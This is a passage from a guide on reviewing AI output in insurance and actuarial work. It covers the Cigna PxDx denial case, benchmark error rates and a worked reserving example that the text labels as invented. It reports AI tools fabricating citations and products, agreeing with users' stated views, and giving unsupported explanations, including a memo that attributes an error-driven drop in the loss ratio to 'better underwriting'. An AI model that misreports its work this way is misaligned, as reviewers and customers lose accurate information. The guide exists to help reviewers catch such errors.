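The best-known insurance case concerns PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna uses to review medical claims, which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023. PxDx checks the procedure on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. According to the reporters, the system flagged mismatches and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told them, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records.

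PxDx, which Cigna developed more than a decade before the report, is much simpler than a language model and seems to work mainly by looking things up in a list. It is relevant here because a doctor is the human in the loop. An insurer could replace it with a much more capable system and leave the reviewer with just as little to do.

Cigna wrongly denied a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a physician, for a $350 blood test. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency and the test confirmed it, but Cigna said the test was not medically necessary. Van Terheyden was unusually persistent and appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it was justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had reviewed the claim properly and still upheld the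 denial, so more time alone would not have saved the claim at that stage.

The doctors' workload is the strongest evidence that the review was nominal. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, according to the scorecards. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Reviewing all 300,000 claims at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for those two months. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about that much, so Cigna's realistic alternatives were to pay for a proper review or to pay the claim.

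Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna later called the article misleading and inflammatory in a motion to dismiss a lawsuit, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using the process both to help pay for high-volume, low-cost tests and to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

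The lawsuit, Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, has been in a federal court in California since July 2023. The plaintiffs claim that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law, Courthouse News reports. Three of the six named plaintiffs dropped out because he accepted that they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's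 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) settled only which claims could go forward if the allegations were true. The judge did not weigh the evidence, so InsuranceNewsNet is wrong to call the decision a partial summary judgment.

No court has yet decided whether they are. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to file their arguments for a class action. Under the existing schedule, the trial would begin on 30 November 2027. A separate lawsuit over UnitedHealth's alleged use of an algorithm to deny care is also unresolved, and Georgetown Law lists disputes over documents in that case as late as February 2026. Both lawsuits are about health claims,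 so they are limited evidence of how underwriters or reserving actuaries review AI output.

### Telling absent review from nominal review

To tell the two failures apart, an employer can ask whether a competent person could have found the error with the information and time she had. In Ayinde the answer is clearly yes. The High Court pointed out that the barrister could have searched the National Archives' case law website, and even a new trainee can do that. In the PxDx case, if ProPublica's account is right, the doctors could not have found the error because they didn't see the patients' files, and without the file even a careful, experienced doctor cannot judge whether a test was necessary.

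Missing review is fairly easy to fix. Somebody has to be responsible for the check, and it helps if the work can't go forward without proof that it was done. For example, in a 2023 British tax tribunal case that the High Court also describes, a taxpayer had cited nine decisions that turned out to be invented, and she asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's own cases were real. The tribunal answered that the authority had supplied a full copy of every judgment, which it could not have done if the cases did not exist.

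Adding another signature does little to fix review that exists in name only. Cabinet approved the South African policy twice, and a doctor signed van Terheyden's denial. To make review meaningful, an employer would have to give the reviewer fewer cases, access to the underlying records and real authority to disagree, all of which cost money. If it won't pay for that, it would be more honest to record that nobody reviews these outputs, so that people who use them later know not to rely on a check that never took place.

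Many real failures are a mixture. The law centre relied on the barrister, and the solicitor in Al-Haroun relied on his client. Each could have checked but seems to have believed that someone else had. Adding reviewers can make this worse if each relies on the others.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports include only errors that somebody caught after the review. In the earlier example of a reviewer who finds 30 of 40 errors, only the ten she missed could become case reports, and only if someone noticed them later. The 30 she caught would go unreported, as would a fake citation that a careful lawyer deletes before filing.

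These cases also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Outsiders found the fake references in all of them: an opposing solicitor, a judge's assistant, an academic and a news outlet. They needed only the published document and a search engine to check whether a reference existed. A poor assumption in a reserve is much harder to expose, because the work is private, actuaries can reasonably disagree about it, and no opponent is paid to attack it. Suppose that 100 errors pass review, of which 20 are invented citations and 80 are errors of judgment. If half of the invented citations come to light but only one in forty of the errors of judgment, the public will hear about ten invented citations and two errors of judgment. Anyone relying on the public cases would then overestimate the share of invented citations, which make up ten of the twelve known errors but only 20 of all 100.

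This bias can affect rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires verification in filings that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The change is a sensible response to the cases courts have seen. It would catch the 18 invented cases in Al-Haroun, but a lawyer could comply with it by accurately citing a real case that is irrelevant to the argument.

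The largest collection of case reports is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Charlotin maintains. It lists court decisions that found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI system made up, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 129 cases in mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), and 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a post on a personal blog. The most recent count, by the software vendor Vaquill (2026), was 2,184 cases on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. That is about five new entries a day since June.

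The number of recorded cases could have grown without lawyers getting worse at checking. More people may be using AI for legal work, judges and opponents may have learned to look for fakes, or readers may be sending Charlotin more examples, including old ones. The database also includes parties who may have no lawyer. Most importantly, an error rate can't be calculated without the number of filings that used AI. If the 2,184 cases came from 100,000 such filings, about 2% led to a recorded problem, and if they came from ten million, about 0.02% did. Even that rate would understate how often lawyers let fabrications through, because it would include only those that courts recorded.

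The gap is probably wider in insurance. An insurer that finds an AI error in a reserve or a premium can usually correct it without telling the public, and a customer who pays slightly too much has no way of knowing. Even for denied claims, finding an error depends on the patient appealing. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would not be reviewed again.

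## Tests of AI tools and the errors a reviewer must catch

Benchmarks can show how often AI tools go wrong, which case reports can't. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so researchers can count a model's errors and sort them by type. During 2026 several teams published benchmarks on work similar to an insurer's. The error rates will soon be out of date, but reviewers can learn from the types of error what to look for.

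### Scores on insurance and accounting tasks

In *InsClaimBench* (2026), models receive complete claim files for motor, property and health insurance and decide whether the insurer should pay, and how much. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) places an AI agent in a fictional commercial insurer with its own guidelines and database. The agent has to question a simulated underwriter who gives no more than two facts at a time. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on bookkeeping work such as reconciling accounts and accruing expenses. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) has agents build whole financial spreadsheets from written instructions. The table also includes the harder parts of the actuarial benchmark by Chen and colleagues. The best models get most of that benchmark's exam-style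 knowledge questions right.

| Test | Tasks | Models | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and colleagues, early 2026 | 300 underwriting tasks | 13, best Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Correct final answer | 30% to about 90% |
| Chen and colleagues, July 2026 | 1,149 case questions; 1,152 spreadsheet and coding tasks | Nine, best GPT-5.5 | Every correct option and no other; numbers within 0.2% | Best: 56.3% on cases, 69.2% on spreadsheets and code |
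| Benchek and colleagues, July 2026 | 160 accounting tasks | Nine, best Claude Fable 5 | Share of marking criteria met | Best: 56.4% |
| Yen and colleagues, 2026 | Financial spreadsheets | More than 18 agents, including Claude Code and Codex | Weighted score out of 100 | Best: 92.4 on easy tasks, 72.6 on medium-hard ones |
| *InsClaimBench*, October 2026 | 3,780 claims | Six, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Correct decision; correct decision and amount | 74–80%; 48–73% |

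The rows use different scoring, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Meeting 56.4% of the marking criteria doesn't mean finishing 56.4% of the jobs, since one missed criterion can make a set of accounts unusable. The gap between models and people is clearest for claims. Four claims experts worked through about a tenth of the case families in *InsClaimBench* and reached the reference decision 96.8% of the time, against 80.2% for the best model on the full set. These results call for some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the six models tested, also wrote the claim files.

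Small errors add up over a long task. Each of these claims involves about 23 yes-or-no rules on average. The best model judged 95.5% of individual rules correctly, but no model got every rule right in more than 36.9% of claims. That is roughly what independent errors would produce, since 0.955 multiplied by itself 23 times is about 0.35. If a model misjudges one rule out of 23, a reviewer who spot-checks three at random has only a 13% chance of finding the error.

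A model's general score is a poor guide to how well it will perform a particular task. *ActuBench* (2026) evaluated 50 models on actuarial questions using two methods, which ranked them quite differently. In *Operationalizing LLMs*, a guide for the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, Balona (2025) advises actuaries to build tests from their own tasks, with representative data and answers they have worked out beforehand.

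### Invented and outdated sources

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Case citations, mortality tables and industry loss ratios follow such regular patterns that a model can produce convincing ones without a source. For example, an insurance report might include a "market average" loss ratio of 64.2% that nobody published.

In 2024, Dahl and colleagues measured error rates on legal questions of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, as *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) recounts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which commercial research tools that look up real documents before answering still went wrong on 17% to 33% of queries. The same paper reports that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from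 mid-2024.

Models also generate false information about the company using them. In the underwriting test by Dsouza and colleagues, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano recommended insurance products that weren't in the company's guidelines 58% to 66% of the time, although they could look the guidelines up. Their output also included questions to the underwriter that were irrelevant to the task. The reviewer has to trace each item to its source and delete any that has none, which is tedious.

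Other sources are real but out of date. A model's training text covers many years and may contain far more about an old rule than about its replacement. For example, a model might still give August 2026 as the start of the EU AI Act's duties for life and health insurance pricing, although the EU has postponed them. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that a cited authority must be genuine and must apply in the relevant jurisdiction on the relevant date.

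Dsouza and colleagues deliberately included versions of the standard industry codes from different years in their database, as a trap. An agent can query the wrong year's table and get a valid code with no error message, so the reviewer has to compare the version and effective date of each rule or table with the official one. Scores also varied by location. On the actuarial cases, GPT-5.5 scored 55.0% on North American exam material, 43.4% on British material and 74.0% on material from elsewhere, though the exams may differ in difficulty.

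### Misread policies and data

Insurance policies often grant cover, exclude part of it and then restore some of what they excluded. A construction policy might exclude faulty work but cover the damage it causes to sound parts of the building, unless the contractor knew about the fault. A model can find all three clauses and still combine them wrongly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested for this error using wording based on London market clauses for defective construction, and similar rules from immigration law and an invented law on spacecraft. In their March 2026 tests, every error was a wrongful refusal, such as denying a valid claim.

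Some of these errors recurred consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly. When the researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, it got all 70 runs wrong. All three researchers work for Aethis, which sells a rule engine as an alternative to language models, so they have an interest in the result. The engine's perfect score on the benchmark means little, because it executed the same rules that defined the correct answers.

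AI tools make similar errors with life insurance contracts. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) includes a case in which a policy owner wants to borrow against a policy after one year. One of the contracts has no clause on loans, so the correct answer was "not applicable". The models' errors there seemed to come from using a different decision rule, not necessarily from missing text. In another case, Gemini and ChatGPT often cited a phrase such as "term life insurance" as evidence for contracts to which the question didn't apply. The phrase is in the document, so the reviewer has to check whether it answers the question.

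All six models in *InsClaimBench* scored lowest, at 70% to 76%, on deciding what happened and what caused the loss. The researchers also changed one fact in a claim to see whether the models would update their judgments. When the change should have reversed a model's judgment on a whole stage of the claim, the models failed to update 29% to 40% of the time, even though they had judged the original claim correctly. A reviewer can run a similar test by moving the date of loss to the day after the policy expired. If the system still recommends payment, it isn't using the policy dates properly. To check endorsements, which are amendments attached to a policy, she can list every one on the schedule and mark where the analysis deals with it.

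A misread table is easier to catch. If a system takes paid claims from the incurred claims column, which includes estimates of future payments, the total usually won't match the ledger. A reviewer can check one or two column totals against the ledger in a few minutes.

### Formula errors and the ICAEW checklist

Models are good at short calculations, but *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) found that mistakes at intermediate steps compound as the number of steps grows. When models failed Chen and colleagues' actuarial spreadsheet and coding tasks, it was more often because they misused a function or chose the wrong actuarial model or formula than because they couldn't operate the software, which was seldom the cause.

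Yen and colleagues describe two errors that a reviewer would miss by comparing totals. In one workbook, an agent running Claude added up the wrong four quarters to get a year's earnings, but the quarters were so similar that the answer happened to be right. In the other, the agent had to simulate trading over more than 1,000 rows and pasted in finished numbers instead of writing formulas. The numbers were correct, but nobody could trace how the agent got them, and they wouldn't change if an assumption did. A reviewer can find pasted numbers by changing an input, such as raising the inflation rate from 3% to 5%, and looking for cells that should have changed but didn't. To catch the wrong four quarters, she has to click on the formula and read the range.

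The fullest practical list is in ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), which the institute for chartered accountants in England and Wales published on 5 June. It draws on Ian Schnoor, who runs the Financial Modeling Institute, an accreditation body. The reviewer should look for:

- missing sections, such as the assumptions, scenarios or summary
- hidden sheets, rows or columns, and links to other files
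- inputs that she can't tell apart from outputs
- "dead numbers", meaning fixed values inside formulas
- formulas that change from one month or year to the next, or that are too long to follow
- a balance sheet that balances only because of a "plug", a figure worked out backwards to close the gap
- incomplete debt schedules, and debts, assets or liabilities that turn negative for no good reason
- assets depreciated too far, or sales beyond what the company could produce
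- built-in checks that are missing, or that work only in the first forecast year

ICAEW also warns about oversimplified models, confident misstatements and different answers to the same request. Most of the list also applies to insurance. In a reserving workbook, the plug (a figure inserted to force a total) could be an "other adjustments" line that brings the total back to last quarter's. Nearly all of these checks need only patience and a knowledge of spreadsheets, but an actuary could not use them to judge whether the growth assumptions are sound.

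A changed formula is one example of a broader problem, an unstated change in assumptions or method. An instruction such as "update the reserve" leaves many choices to the system, which may make them differently each quarter. Suppose last quarter's projection included a tail factor of 1.02, which adds 2% for payments after the last year in the triangle, and this quarter's leaves it out. On £50 million of projected claims, the omission reduces the reserve by £1 million, and the draft may attribute the fall to better claims experience. The reviewer can compare the two quarters' assumptions, then run the old method on the new data to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the claims.

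### Omissions

On the actuarial case questions, a model scored only if it chose every correct option and no others. Chen and colleagues then re-marked the answers, giving half credit for choosing some of the correct options. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 55.5% to 69.5% and GPT-5.5's from 56.3% to 64.3%. The researchers conclude that the models more often left out a necessary condition than misunderstood the case. The case files averaged 58,000 tokens (perhaps 40,000 words), and the evidence for one answer could be scattered through them.

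A claim summary might leave out a doctor's note that the back pain began before the accident. KPMG's *Navigating AI model review* (2026) recommends a groundedness check for such summaries, which traces each statement back to the original document. This catches additions and distortions, but it misses the omitted note because no statement in the summary refers to it. The reviewer therefore also has to check whether each important item in the file appears in the summary. A form of judge-first review helps, in which the reviewer lists what the summary must contain before reading it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) similarly focuses on showing reviewers what is missing and what is unsupported in summaries of sworn witness statements.

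### Unsupported explanations and agreement with the user

The sample reserving explanation mentioned earlier linked a rise in IBNR to larger payments on 2021 accidents. Causal explanations like this are hard to justify, but models readily write them when someone wants advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) six sets of business figures that showed a correlation but couldn't prove a cause. In one, firms that had adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, but they also differed from non-adopters in size and industry.

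The models named a specific alternative explanation in 92% to 100% of answers when asked to examine the figures academically, but in 7% to 18% when asked for advice to present at a management meeting. Nearly all the cautious answers to the management request came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the matter. Where the user wanted a recommendation or help explaining one, only 1 answer in 200 was suitably cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 marked all the answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of them by hand and agreed with 90% of the marks, and the drop is too large for marking errors to explain. The scenarios were all about adopting AI, so the rates for insurance could differ.

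A reviewer can test an explanation by asking what else changed at the same time, and whether the figures also moved where the supposed cause was absent. If a draft attributes higher motor claims to a new repair network, she would check whether claims also rose in regions that don't use the network.

A related failure is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated view. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that match what they already think, and developers use such ratings in training, so models may learn to agree. An actuary who writes "the reserve looks too high, explain why" will probably get a list of reasons. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues, without measuring it, that this is the most likely harm to people without a lawyer, because the answer is built on their mistaken idea of the law. The reviewer should read the instruction as well as the output. If the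 instruction shows which answer its writer wanted, the reviewer can ask the question neutrally in a new session, or state the opposite view and see whether the system agrees with that too.

### Different answers to the same request

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same request can produce different results. Benchek and colleagues ran each accounting task eight times. The top model, Muse Spark 1.1, got 21.5% of tasks fully correct at least once, but no model got all eight attempts right on more than 2.6% of tasks (GPT-5.6 Sol). An accountant who adopts a tool after one good result may therefore overestimate its reliability. In the underwriting test, success fell by up to 20% when the models had to succeed repeatedly on the same task.

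Vendors also change models without renaming them. GPT-5.4's score on Simpson and colleagues' construction insurance cases rose from 96.6% in March 2026 to 100% in April, with the same model name and prompt. Users would have had no more warning if the score had fallen. For important work, the reviewer can have the request run several times and compare the results, and she should record the prompt, the date and any version information the vendor gives.

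### Unfair treatment across many outputs

A reviewer cannot tell from a single output that a system treats one group worse than another. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 honest claimants in one part of a city and 100 of every 1,000 in another. Each flag may have a plausible reason, such as a recent policy or an earlier claim, so a handler who reviews them one at a time has no grounds to object. The difference shows up only when someone counts the wrong flags in each area and compares the rates.

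Such differences can come from past data. If investigators used to look harder at claims from one district, they found more fraud there, and a model trained on their records will direct them there again. KPMG advises insurers to compare a fraud model's performance across demographic groups, using measures such as "demographic parity", which compares the share of each group that the model flags, or "equal opportunity", which for fraud would compare the share of actual frauds it catches in each group. Neither directly measures the harm to honest claimants, so an insurer should also compare false-alarm rates. These comparisons are a job for model validators, but output reviewers can help by recording which flags they overturn, because validators need those records to count false alarms.

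### Using AI to check AI

Fluent wording is little evidence of accuracy, because a model writes just as fluently when the content is wrong. Urosevic (2025), in *Garbage in, garbage out*, reports that Frederic Ling, an executive at the insurer Liberty Mutual, fears junior underwriters will present AI output so convincingly that nobody notices how shallow the analysis is. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound. In *InsClaimBench*, some payouts were correct despite wrong judgments along the way. If an insurer is right to pay nothing on a claim but refuses it for the wrong reason, it gives the customer a false explanation and may lose on appeal.

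Reviewers cannot rely on asking the system whether its answer is correct. Schnoor told ICAEW that he has asked AI tools to check for links to external files and got a wrong answer. When he pointed out the links, the reply was "You're so right. How did I miss that?" The system checks its answer with the same training that produced it, and with that answer already in its context. The 70 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 show that a wrong answer can also be perfectly consistent.

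A more specific question can work better. Okumura followed each piece of management advice with one sentence asking the model to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships. Between 71% and 100% of the answers that had lacked caution then named a specific problem with the evidence. But caution was warranted in all six scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether the same sentence would also lead a model to raise doubts about a well-supported explanation. Simpson and colleagues found this kind of side effect when they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to look harder for exemptions. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the prompt introduced 20 wrongful approvals, and overall accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

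ICAEW suggests asking for the same thing in slightly different words and comparing the results. If the answers conflict, the reviewer knows that at least one is wrong and where to look, but she learns much less if they agree.

A second system can find errors, and KPMG lists using one among the ways to review claim summaries. When Yen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark the spreadsheets, it matched expert judgments 92% of the time and spotted the wrong quarters behind the right total. However, it had a model solution to compare them with, which a reviewer of live work lacks. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) set a harder test, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply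 that about three in five of its flags were false alarms. All five models tested struggled with the subtler errors.

Different AI systems make some of the same mistakes. Developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors are more common between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge and found that they still tended to be wrong in the same places.

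*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of its ten AI judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r the correlation. The ten judges are therefore equivalent to 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, independent ones. If two checkers each misjudge 10% of outputs and their errors are independent, both misjudge the same output 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.21, they do so about 2.9% of the time. The second checker still helps, but almost three times as many errors get past the pair as would if their errors were independent. Adding more judges may not fix this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the whole panel because the weaker judges tended to outvote it together.

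Ling worries about a "circular approach" in which chatbots reinforce one another's outputs and everyone assumes they must be right. A reviewer can avoid this by making at least one check without a language model, such as recalculating the figure in a spreadsheet, reading the signed policy or phoning the claims department.

### How the mix of errors is changing

Some crude errors seem to be getting rarer. Schnoor dates the change in financial modelling to February 2026 and calls the earlier tools "lousy". That is one expert's impression, but it fits the score of 92.4 on easy spreadsheets. In late 2025, *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025), a Chinese insurance benchmark, found that the model Qwen3-32B was more logically rigorous in the version that reasons step by step. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) found that mathematics was already less of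 an obstacle for agents than finding the right files and delivering the finished work.

Fabrication is an exception to the improvement in newer models, at least so far. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) asked five models for computer code and measured how often they referred to software packages that don't exist. The rate ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. The best 2024 model, GPT-4 Turbo, had also scored 3.6%. Some of the five are their makers' smaller models, so the strongest ones may do better. Still, these results and the ChatGPT citation results are a good reason to keep checking sources.

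AI tools clearly still make errors of judgement and omission. These account for much of what the models got wrong on the actuarial cases and the insurance claims, and spreadsheet scores fell by 20 points between easy and medium-hard tasks. It is less certain that such errors make up a growing share, because none of these benchmarks tests several generations of models on the same insurance tasks and sorts the errors each time. Researchers also tend to drop tasks that models have mastered, so newer benchmarks would contain more judgement errors even if the tools' behaviour had not changed.

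If the mix of errors is shifting, a reviewer's detection rate will change even when her skill does not. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 60 crude errors and 20 errors of judgement, and she catches 90% of the crude errors and 30% of the errors of judgement. She finds 60 of the 80, or 75%. A better tool then cuts the crude errors to five and leaves the 20 errors of judgement. She now finds an average of 10.5 of the 25, or 42%. Fewer errors get past her, roughly 15 instead of 20, but nearly all of them are errors of judgement, and the drafts contain far fewer obvious mistakes to make her suspicious.

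## A worked example: checking an AI-written reserving memo

The small motor insurer in this example, its figures and the AI-written memo below are invented. The insurer began trading in January 2023, and at the end of 2025 it needs a claims reserve for the accidents it hasn't finished paying for. It has to estimate this amount because some injured people are still having treatment, some disputes are in court, and a few drivers haven't reported their accidents yet.

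The actuary starts with what the insurer has paid so far. Amounts are in thousands of pounds, and each payment figure includes all earlier payments for accidents in the same year.

| Accident year | Premium | Paid by 12 months | Paid by 24 months | Paid by 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,650 |
| 2024 | 2,880 | 1,200 | 1,800 | |
| 2025 | 3,360 | 1,400 | | |

### The correct calculation

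The empty cells are for future dates, and the chain-ladder method fills them by assuming that payments for newer accident years will grow as those for older years did. Between 12 and 24 months, payments for 2023 accidents grew from 1,000 to 1,500, a factor of 1.5, and payments for 2024 accidents grew from 1,200 to 1,800, also a factor of 1.5. Only the 2023 accident year has reached 36 months, and its payments grew from 1,500 to 1,650 between 24 and 36 months, a factor of 1.1.

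The example treats claims as fully paid at 36 months to keep the arithmetic short. Real motor claims take longer. In *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, a textbook for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Friedland (2010) derives factors for US private car insurance that imply insurers have paid only about 84.5% of the eventual total by that point.

The next step is to estimate each year's ultimate claims, meaning the total cost once every claim is settled. For 2023 that is the 1,650 already paid. For 2024 it is 1,800 × 1.1 = 1,980. Claims from 2025 have both periods of growth ahead, so they need both factors, which gives 1,400 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 2,310. The three years total 5,940. The insurer has paid 4,850, which leaves a reserve of 1,090.

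### What the memo contains

An AI agent with access to the same file drafts the memo. For 2025 it multiplies by 1.5 and leaves out the 1.1.

| Accident year | Paid so far | Ultimate in memo | Correct ultimate | Reserve in memo | Correct reserve | Loss ratio in memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,650 | 1,650 | 1,650 | 0 | 0 | 68.75% |
| 2024 | 1,800 | 1,980 | 1,980 | 180 | 180 | 68.75% |
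| 2025 | 1,400 | 2,100 | 2,310 | 700 | 910 | 62.5% |
| Total | 4,850 | 5,730 | 5,940 | 880 | 1,090 | |

The memo's reserve of 880 is 210, or 19%, too low. Its totals still add up, because 4,850 plus 880 is 5,730. The loss ratio, which is claims divided by premium, falls from 68.75% to 62.5% in 2025, and the memo attributes this to better underwriting (choosing or pricing customers more carefully). Nothing in the file supports that explanation, and the memo does not mention the file's note, "Claim payments slower in 2025".

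The missing factor resembles the formula errors that Chen and colleagues found in their actuarial tests. Igor Nikitin and Jose Sanchez describe similar errors in the March 2026 AI Bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. Sanchez, who is both an actuary and a software engineer, added a death benefit to a pension model twice. His usual method took six hours. Having AI write as much of the code as possible took eight, even though he had solved the problem the day before. One person doing one task proves little about speed. But the AI's calculations were often "almost right", as 2,100 is here, and Nikitin and Sanchez consider such errors more dangerous than obvious ones because they can survive a first review.

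### Taking the memo through the checks

The reviewer first checks the premiums and payments in the memo against the insurer's ledger. She also checks the payments made during 2025 alone, which were 1,400 on new accidents, 600 on those from 2024 and 150 on those from 2023, or 2,150 in all. All the figures agree. The check was still worth doing because a wrong input would also have made her own calculation wrong.

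Then she recomputes the ultimates, preferably before looking at the memo's. She gets 2,310 for 2025, but the memo has 2,100. The ratio is exactly 1.1, so she knows which factor is missing. A reviewer who only looked up the memo's numbers might well have missed the error, because the 1,400 is in the data, 1.5 is the right factor for the first period, and the multiplication is correct.

The error is also easy to overlook, because an estimate that is missing a factor of 1.1 still looks reasonable. Somebody would surely notice a larger omission, such as stopping after the first period. In Friedland's US data, payments on 2007 accidents need a combined factor of 2.39 at 12 months, of which the first period accounts for 1.70, so stopping there would cut the estimate from about $65 billion to $46 billion.

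She could also catch the error by comparing loss ratios across years. The ratio is 68.75% for two years, then falls to 62.5% in 2025. Loss ratios do move, so the drop doesn't prove there is an error, but it gives her a reason to check the 2025 figure. This comparison would work even if she had made the same slip in her own spreadsheet. With the correct ultimate, the 2025 ratio is also 68.75%, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the error.

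The memo's explanation is harmful because the fall in the loss ratio was a warning sign, and a reader who accepts "better underwriting" has a reason to stop worrying about it. So the reviewer asks for a source. If the insurer had become more selective, she would expect a change in its underwriting guidelines, a different mix of customers or fewer claims per policy. Friedland's suggested questions for an underwriting executive cover the first two. The payments don't support the explanation either, since the insurer had paid 41.7% of premium at 12 months in each of the three years.

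An unsupported explanation can also lead to bad decisions elsewhere in the company. Suppose the managers believe the 62.5% loss ratio and cut prices by 9%, expecting the ratio to return to its usual level. On the same claims, the true ratio would rise to about 75.6%.

Finally, she checks the file for anything the memo left out and finds the note about payments. A second AI draft might have included the note, but she couldn't count on that. In the same bulletin, Jeff Heaton of the reinsurer RGA shows two AI summaries of one synthetic medical file, and only the first mentions that the patient didn't smoke.

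### Why the corrected reserve is still doubtful

As with the earlier claims backlog, a change in payment speed distorts the chain-ladder result, this time downwards. At the old speed, the insurer pays 60.6% of a year's total in the first 12 months (1 divided by 1.65). The note doesn't give a figure for the slowdown, so suppose the share for 2025 was 56%. The 1,400 would then be 56% of 2,500, and the total reserve would be 1,280 instead of 1,090. The loss ratio for 2025 would be 74.4%, the worst of the three years. Each further percentage point of slowdown adds about 45 to the reserve.

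Recomputing can't reveal this, since the same payments and factors always produce 1,090. Comparing loss ratios doesn't help either, because the corrected ones are identical. But the steady 41.7% at 12 months looks less reassuring once the reviewer has read the note. If the insurer was paying more slowly and still paid the same share of premium, the claims have probably become more expensive.

There is also some evidence against a general slowdown. Payments on 2024 accidents still grew by a factor of 1.5 during 2025, as those accidents went from 12 to 24 months old. A slowdown across all claims should have reduced that growth, unless those claims were also getting worse. Perhaps the delay affected only new claims, or lasted a few weeks in spring, or whoever wrote the note was mistaken. Friedland advises actuaries to look for confirmation in the data both when managers report a change and when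 they report none. Before deciding whether to add 190 to the reserve, the reviewer should phone the claims department to ask which claims slowed down, when the slowdown began and whether it is continuing, and request the number of claims closed each quarter.

With more data she could also change the method. Friedland describes running chain-ladder on reported claims, which are payments plus the claims handlers' estimates for open cases. This depends much less on payment speed, but it assumes that the handlers are estimating as cautiously as before. Alternatively, she could use Berquist and Sherman's 1977 technique, which adjusts past payments for the change in settlement speed before projecting them. The invented file has no case estimates or claim counts, so she can't use either method yet.

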